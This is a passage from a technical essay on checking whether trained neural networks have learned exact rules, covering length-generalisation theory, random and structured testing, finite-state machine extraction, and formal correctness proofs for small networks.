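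Abudy and colleagues suggest that when gradient descent generalises, it does so because it fails to minimise the loss fully. In the parity experiments, however, the states merged just as the training loss reached zero, which is hard to reconcile with this as a general explanation.

### A guarantee for short programs

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) also prove a theorem about preferring short descriptions, in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*. They define a small programming language with loops, additions and comparisons, and show how to turn each program into a network with a short description. They then consider the network with the shortest description among those that fit n random examples of a program's behaviour.

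The proof counts networks. Suppose the program has an exact network of s bits. The shortest network that fits has at most s bits too, and fewer than $2^{s+1}$ networks are that short. A network with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the chance that any such network fits them all is at most

$$2^{s+1}(1-\varepsilon)^n \leq 2^{s+1}e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

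For s = 1,000 and ε = 1%, about 70,000 examples make this chance very small. The same reasoning applies to a program that checks whether a number up to N is prime. The shortest network that fits the data has an error rate of order (ln N)/n, even though no one designed it to detect primes.

A network can have a low error rate without having learned the rule. Most numbers are not prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" is right about 95% of the time for numbers up to a billion. The adder that fails only on carry runs longer than 20 also errs rarely on random 100-digit binary sums. The argument requires at least seven million examples to rule out every 1,000-bit network with an error rate that low, and about $10^{63}$ to rule out a network that gets a single pair of 100-digit numbers wrong. Chatterjee and Sudijono also note that their results do not cover inputs longer than those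 in training.

The shortest network that fits the data may still be exact. It would be, for example, if the only alternative were a faulty adder with extra states, but the theorem doesn't guarantee exactness in general. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient descent, which does not search for the shortest network.

### When each tendency appears

Gradient descent has produced rules that work far beyond the training examples mainly when the network had to learn only a few repeated steps, the examples showed most of those steps, and the initial weights introduced few distinctions of their own. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer that reasons through trees step by step. The weights start at zero, and the training distribution gives equal probability to every binary tree of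 a fixed depth. Gradient descent brings the loss to zero, and the trained transformer also reasons correctly about trees outside the training set.

Networks have learned inexact rules when the inputs that distinguish the candidate rules were rare, when other features of the problem predicted the answer, or when a penalty discouraged the weights that the exact rule needed. Training on written-out reasoning can greatly reduce reliance on those predictive features. György and colleagues trained a transformer this way on Zhang and colleagues' rules-first problems, and it scored 100% on new rules-first problems and 99.9% on labels-first problems. This is a great improvement on training with answers alone, but it is still not exact.

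Even under favourable conditions, the outcome can still vary between training runs. The Neural GPU's results varied with the seed. Papazov and colleagues' ordinary binary adders all started from the same weights, but whether they passed the repeated-digit tests depended on the learning-rate schedule.

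## How can one check that a learned rule is exact?

Similar training runs can produce different rules, so each trained network needs its own check. The easiest check is to test the network on random inputs, but a network can pass every test and still be wrong on a great many other inputs.

### What random tests establish

Suppose a network is wrong on a share p of the sums from which a test draws. It gets n independent random sums right with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, a perfect score rules out that value of p at the 95% confidence level. The remaining values satisfy

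$$(1-p)^n \geq 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad p \leq \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

With n = 10,000 and no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 0.03%. There are $4^{100}$ pairs of 100-bit numbers, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, so the network could still be wrong on nearly $5 \times 10^{56}$ of them. An adder that fails on every carry run of 20 or more columns is wrong on about 0.004% of these sums. Ruling out such an adder would take about 77,000 sums without a mistake. If the adder failed only on carry runs of 30 or more columns, ruling it out would take about 90 million.

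The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester used. A perfect score on random 100-bit sums gives no guarantee for 200-bit sums, or for the sums people actually need. One can test every input when there are few enough, as with an 8-bit adder, but addition in general has infinitely many.

### Probes aimed at likely failures

A structured probe can reveal far more than a random test. In binary, the single sum of 1 and a row of thirty 1s exposes a failure that 10,000 random sums would probably miss. Price and colleagues tested long carries, padded zeros, and pairs of numbers whose product in base b is $b^{100}$ or $b^{100} - 1$. In decimal, these products are a 1 followed by 100 zeros and a row of 100 nines. A network with less than 1% error on random 100-digit products failed much more often on these problems.

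Papazov and colleagues report two measures of length generalisation for their grid controllers. Uniform length generalisation requires a controller to solve only ten random problems of a given length. Robust length generalisation also requires it to solve every problem of that length in which each of the two numbers repeats a single digit (four pairs in binary, 100 in decimal).

Ten random successes alone rule out only error rates above 26%, so the repeated digits are an important part of the test. For both measures, the search tries the longest length first and stops if the controller passes. Otherwise it narrows down the length at which the controller starts to fail, assuming that it also fails at every greater length. A reported result of "at least 5,000 digits" therefore means that the controller passed at 5,000 digits, not that it was tested at every shorter length.

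During these tests, as in training, the controller reads the symbols that the teacher read. If its actions all match the teacher's, it would also succeed on its own, because each matching action leaves the grid as the teacher left it, and the next symbol is therefore the same. Rounding complicates this, because the tests of the ordinary transducers multiply many matrices in parallel, while a controller working alone multiplies them one at a time and may round differently.

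A probe's usefulness depends on the method the network uses. Repeated digits test long carries in these controllers, but they would be a poor test for a network that works column by column. In binary, if both numbers are rows of 1s, every column starts its own carry, and if one is a row of 0s, there are no carries. In decimal, if the digits total nine in one column, they total nine in every column, so no carry ever starts. An adder that could not pass a carry through even one column could therefore get all 100 pairs of repeated digits right.

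A program can search for failures that people have not thought to test for. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) examined recurrent networks with 100% accuracy on both their training and test data. Their search compared each network with a small finite-state machine extracted from it, and found inputs that some of the networks got wrong.

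### A test that needs only short inputs

He and Wu devised a test to detect rules that depend on a coordinate, such as a position or a step number. They call it Leibniz's test, after his argument that shifting everything in the world by the same amount would change nothing. If a rule ignores the step number, adding 460 to every step number should not change any answer.

To try the test, they retrained their controllers with an extra input, either the step number or the counter readings, which the controllers do not normally receive. In some runs, they then shifted the step numbers on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols by up to 460, so that a short input had the step numbers of a long one. In other runs, they shifted all the counter readings by up to 1,155.

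On reversing a string, repeating a string and working with a stack, the shift changed at most 0.05% of the answers, and the controllers were exact on inputs of 500 symbols. On arithmetic modulo 5, every controller that received the step number changed 33–55% of its answers when given the step numbers of long inputs. These controllers were only 29–67% accurate at length 500, so the short test had correctly indicated which runs would fail.

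The test can be run without knowing the right answers, since it only compares a network's answers before and after the shift. But the tester can only shift quantities they have access to. The faulty 14-state adder stores its count of the digits in its own state, so there is no separate number to shift. A network that fails the test is very likely to fail on long inputs. Passing rules out only one possible cause of failure.

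### Why no test length is always enough

For ordinary finite-state machines, a finite test can show whether a learned rule is exact. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) considers machines that answer yes or no to each string of 0s and 1s. If the right machine has c states, a learner that always picks the smallest machine that fits the examples will find it from the correct answers for all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols.

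The machine for parity has two states, so the seven strings of up to two symbols, counting the empty string, are enough to determine its full transition table. The answers for the empty string, 0 and 1 show that the machine starts in "even", stays there on a 0 and moves to "odd" on a 1. The answers for 10 and 11 show that it stays in "odd" on a 0 and returns to "even" on a 1.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a class of rules has a computable bound of this kind if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions in the class define the same rule. Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matched brackets, have no computable bound because no algorithm can decide this for them.

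Papazov and colleagues prove that for grid controllers, too, no algorithm can take any two controllers and calculate a length L such that agreement on all inputs of up to L symbols guarantees agreement on every input. The proof uses pairs of controllers that simulate the same program for one step per input symbol, then stop, and differ only if the program has halted. Given L, one could run both controllers on every input of up to L symbols, since each run simulates a limited number of steps. Any disagreement would show that the program halts, and complete agreement would show that it never does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts.

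The theorem still allows a proof that a particular controller is correct, but a trained grid controller has far too many possible states to check directly. A proof is practical only if a much smaller machine behaves the same way.

### Extracting a small machine

A made-up network shows how extraction works and how it can mislead. The network tracks the carry in binary addition with a single number h, which starts at 0. A column with two 1s sets h to 1, and a column with two 0s resets it to 0. A column with a single 1 should leave the carry unchanged, but the network multiplies h by 0.97. It treats any h above 0.5 as a carry. A carry therefore lasts through 22 consecutive columns with a single 1, after which h is about 0.512, but is lost at the 23rd, when h falls to about 0.496.

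Weiss and colleagues extract machines with Angluin's L\* algorithm, which learns a finite-state machine by asking questions. Here it can ask the network whether a carry leaves the last column of any input it chooses. Seven questions are enough for a first proposal:

| Columns, from the right | Does a carry leave? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Set | Yes |
| Clear | No |
| Pass | No |
| Set, set | Yes |
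| Set, clear | No |
| Set, pass | Yes |

The two-state carry machine fits these answers, so L\* proposes it. The next step is to check whether the proposal matches the network on every input, which nobody can do directly. Weiss and colleagues approximate this check by dividing the network's internal values into cells and treating each cell as one state of a second machine. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the result as a process with three participants, the network and the two machines. When the two machines disagree on an input, running the network on that input shows which is wrong.

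At first, all values of h are in one cell, but the proposed machine assigns 0 and 1 to different states. The network's answers for these two values differ, so the algorithm splits the cell between them. It then explores from h = 1. A "pass" leads to 0.97, which is in the same cell as 1 and also gives the answer "yes". The algorithm has already explored that cell, so it goes no further. It has found no disagreement and accepts the two-state machine.

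The extracted machine adds perfectly even though the network does not. Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two small machines does not guarantee that either matches the network. The method does guarantee that every counterexample it reports is real and that actual inputs justify every state of the extracted machine. A counterexample to the intended rule therefore proves that the network is inexact, but extracting the intended rule is only evidence that the network is exact. For some networks, extraction was also slow and produced machines with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limited time or size.

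Earlier methods fixed the cells in advance. One divides the range of each hidden number into q intervals. With q = 2, a network with 8 hidden numbers has 256 cells, but one with 100 has about $10^{30}$. Weiss and colleagues avoid this growth by starting with one cell and adding another only when an input shows it is needed.

### Grouping nearby states

Papazov and colleagues run a trained controller on sampled problems and record its internal state at every step. They link any two recorded states within distance ε of each other and treat each linked group as one state of a machine. If a group leads to several others on the same symbol, they merge those others. If a merged group contains states that act differently on the same symbol, they halve ε and start again.

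We can apply this to the invented network with ε = 0.05 and sums of up to ten columns. The recorded values are 0 and a series from 1 down to 0.76, with gaps of at most 0.03. They form two groups, and the result is again the exact carry machine. If we include a sum in which a carry must cross 29 columns, the series continues down to 0.41. The upper group now includes values on both sides of 0.5, which lead to different digits. Halving ε twice makes every value a separate state. The extracted machine then counts the columns and drops the carry, as the network does.

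So the result depends on whether the sampled runs include the failure. Papazov and colleagues tracked when adding more runs stopped changing the machine:

| Task | States in teacher | Sampled runs | States extracted | Unchanged from run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 100 | 22 | 4 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | 61 | 42 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | 52 | 143 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 2,000 | 182 | 1,870 |
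| Running other programs | 15 | 100 | 44 | 23 |

The evidence is weakest for decimal multiplication, where the machine kept changing until about 130 runs before the end. The addition samples had at most ten digits, so they could not reveal a slow drift like that of the invented network. Separate tests on 5,000-digit numbers provide some evidence against such a drift.

The extracted machines have more states than the teacher, partly because the method leaves a response undefined if it never occurs in a run. The method keeps two states separate if they have different undefined responses, even when they serve the same function.

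### Reading the machine from the weights

The Softmax transducers allow a more direct method because their matrices contain probabilities, such as those of each next state given the current state and symbol. If a column is (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), one takes the second state as the next state. Doing the same for every column, including those for the symbol to write and the direction to move, gives a machine with no undefined responses.

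This machine is more likely to match the network if one probability in each column is close to 1. Papazov and colleagues therefore train the network for another 5,000 steps with a penalty that averages

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

over the columns. The penalty is 0 for a column such as (0, 1, 0), 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). Its weight grows from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ during these steps. By the end, the largest probability in every column of the two arithmetic controllers differed from 1 by less than $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The extracted machines had 17 states for binary addition, 52 for binary multiplication and 28 for running other programs.

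### Proofs that cover every input

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs that an extracted machine takes exactly the same steps as the teacher on every valid input. Five are for machines they found by grouping states, and three are for machines they read from the probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and programs check the finite parts of the proofs.

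The proofs for binary addition divide the teacher's work into 27 phases, such as looking for the plus sign or passing on a carry, and match each phase with one or more states of the extracted machine. They then compare the two machines' responses to every symbol that can occur in that phase. For the machine found by grouping states, the comparison for passing on a carry is:

| Symbol read | Teacher, in state 6 | Extracted machine, in state 18 |
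|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes 0, moves left, stays in state 6 | Writes 0, moves left, stays in state 18 |
| 0 | Writes 1, moves down, enters state 7 | Writes 1, moves down, enters state 19 |
| Blank | Writes 1, moves down, enters state 7 | Writes 1, moves down, enters state 20 |

The next phase matches the teacher's state 7 with both state 19 and state 20. The first row covers carries of any length, because after reading a 1 both machines return to their starting states, one cell further left. By induction, if the machines begin in matching states and every step preserves the match, they take the same steps forever. Checking this machine takes only 50 such comparisons, while checking the one for decimal multiplication takes 1,509.

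The proof also has to show that the phases cover everything that can happen on a valid input. For addition, it follows the number to the left of the plus sign. Write A for its starting value and $b_0, b_1, \ldots$ for the digits of the right-hand number from the right. After the teacher has processed k of these digits, the left-hand number is

$$C_k = A + \sum_{j<k} b_j\,2^j.$$

Each round adds the next digit in the right place, so once all the digits are gone the left-hand number is the full sum. The argument works for numbers of different lengths and numbers with leading zeros.

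The faulty 14-state adder would fail one of the comparisons in this check. In the phase where the teacher searches for the plus sign, a correct controller must keep moving right whenever it reads a digit, but the faulty adder stops at the fourth digit.

The other proofs cover multiplication and the controller that runs other programs. The extracted versions of that controller correctly simulate every Turing machine that works on binary strings, on every nonempty binary input.

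### From the extracted program back to the network

Cai and colleagues could prove their recursive networks correct directly, because each call starts from the same blank state. The grid controllers never reset their state, so a proof about a machine extracted from a controller applies to the network itself only under a further assumption.

For machines found by grouping states, the assumption is that no further valid run would change the machine. The invented network seems to satisfy this assumption while the samples contain only short carries, but one long carry changes the machine. Seeing the machine stay the same over many samples therefore supports the assumption but does not prove it.

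The assumption for the Softmax transducers is a numerical condition. Ideally, the internal state would have a 1 for the machine's current state and 0 for every other. If it should be (1, 0) but is really (0.97, 0.03), the total difference is 0.06, which Papazov and colleagues call leakage. Three quantities determine whether the network still picks the right action:

- μ is the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when there is no leakage.
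- ε is the largest leakage at any step on any valid input.
- ρ is the largest rounding error in the score of any action.

Leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε, because the scores are weighted sums of the state's entries with weights between 0 and 1. Rounding can lower the right action's score by ρ and raise another's by ρ. The right action therefore stays ahead if

$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

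With μ = 0.99, ε = 0.06 and ρ = 0.000001, the lead is still about 0.93, so the network takes the same action as the extracted machine and reads the same next symbol. By induction, the network continues to match the machine.

The hard part is showing that ε stays small over runs of any length. In the arithmetic controllers, at most $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of the probability can move to a wrong state at each step. If none of it ever returned, enough could leak in about four million steps to overturn the right action, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers takes about 50 million steps. Steps that merge several states probably undo some of the leakage, but nobody has proved that the leakage stays small enough.

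Anyone who needs guaranteed sums can avoid the problem by running the extracted program or by rounding the network's probabilities to exact 0s and 1s. Rounding would make both ε and ρ zero, as long as the computer multiplies and adds these values exactly. The assumption still matters for whether gradient descent made the original network exact before this rounding.

### Proofs from an understanding of the weights

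Many networks do not resemble a small finite-state machine, so a proof has to work with the weights themselves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but the researchers wanted shorter proofs that would still be feasible for larger networks.

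They first worked out how the transformers find the answer. Attention favours larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying a number's share by about 3.4, and the network then copies the number that gets the most attention. This understanding lets a proof treat many inputs together. One type of proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses the results to bound the accuracy on all inputs. The averages over 151 networks were:

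| Type of proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Checking inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that relies on more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation does not account for every part of the weights. The rest looks like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where it combines in the most harmful way. These worst cases can add up quickly across the parts of a network, even when the actual noise is small. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to the approach.

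All these figures are guarantees of average accuracy, and only a guarantee of 100% would establish exactness. The full check found that the networks gave about 13,000 wrong answers each on average, so they were approximations. The shorter proofs could not have distinguished an exact network from a nearly exact one if they had lost as much accuracy to worst-case assumptions as they did here.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

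*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents even smaller networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to explain what neural networks compute. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family of recurrent networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network that Hilton discusses from this family has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. It is wrong on about one random input in 13,000. The ARC researchers deduced this error rate from the weights alone, and they used their analysis to set the weights by hand so that the network is exact. With those weights, the score for the first position is $x_1 - x_0$ and the second is $x_0 - x_1$. The first score is higher exactly when $x_0$ is the smaller number, so the network is right for every pair of different numbers.

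This kind of analysis soon becomes much harder as networks grow. The largest network that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters and found what several of its neurons compute, but they could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

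By comparison, the binary adder of Papazov and colleagues has 891 weights, and a proof covers the program extracted from it. The proof did not require explaining each weight, because the controller's states fell into a few groups and the resulting program matched a known algorithm. The 432-parameter network works with real numbers and is right about 95% of the time. An explanation of its accuracy must also account for its errors, which no simple algorithm describes. Like the adder, the network that adds numbers modulo 113 with waves is easier to explain, because its weights follow a formula that people can recognise.

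ARC's more modest goal is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for wide networks with random, untrained weights by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. Such a method might estimate how often a trained adder fails even when failures are too rare for random tests to find, but a low estimate would not show that the rate is zero.
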